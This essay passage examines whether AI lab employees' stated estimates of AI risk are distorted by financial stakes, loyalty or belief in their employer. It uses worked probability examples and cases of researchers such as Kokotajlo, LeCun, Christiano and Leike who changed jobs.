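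Employees who stay at a lab have a lot to lose by speaking frankly. In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly hoping to go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan. Suppose an employee has $3 million in shares that she hasn't yet earned the right to keep, and thinks there is a 5% chance that a frank interview would lose her the job. Her expected loss from the interview is $150,000, so she may decide against it even if the company has never punished anyone for speaking. Loyalty also discourages employees from speaking, as Hinton's few months of reserve at Google suggest.

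Belief in the project is probably the hardest motive to separate from honest judgment, because it changes the estimate itself. Suppose a researcher thinks the risk is 15% if her own lab is in the lead and 40% if a less careful one is, and gives her lab an 80% chance of leading. Her overall estimate is:

0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%

If she then loses faith in her employer and decides that the risk is 35% even if her lab leads, the total rises to 36%. She might resign and publish the higher figure in the same month. Outsiders would suspect that she had hidden it for years, or that a new audience had encouraged her to exaggerate, when she had only changed her mind about one company.

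In most recorded cases, people's estimates didn't shift to suit their new jobs, which suggests that motives don't largely determine the estimates. Kokotajlo's figure fell from about 80% to 70% after he left a company that profits from AI for an organisation known for warning about it. LeCun was as unworried after leaving Meta as before. Christiano gave his most alarming estimates for the near future after joining the board that controls OpenAI. Leike, who became more hopeful after joining Anthropic, is the main exception.

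These people were well known and their opinions were on record, so they had more to lose from an obvious reversal than an unknown researcher would. The pressure of a new job could still influence what people choose to mention. Kokotajlo, for example, may hold the same view of the risk as in 2023 but talk about it far more often because that is now his job.

Kokotajlo was also ready to give up his OpenAI shares, and Coxon gave up the chance to earn shares at Anthropic. People rarely do this for a belief they don't hold, so these choices are good evidence that both were sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. People have also given up fortunes for beliefs they sincerely held that were wrong.
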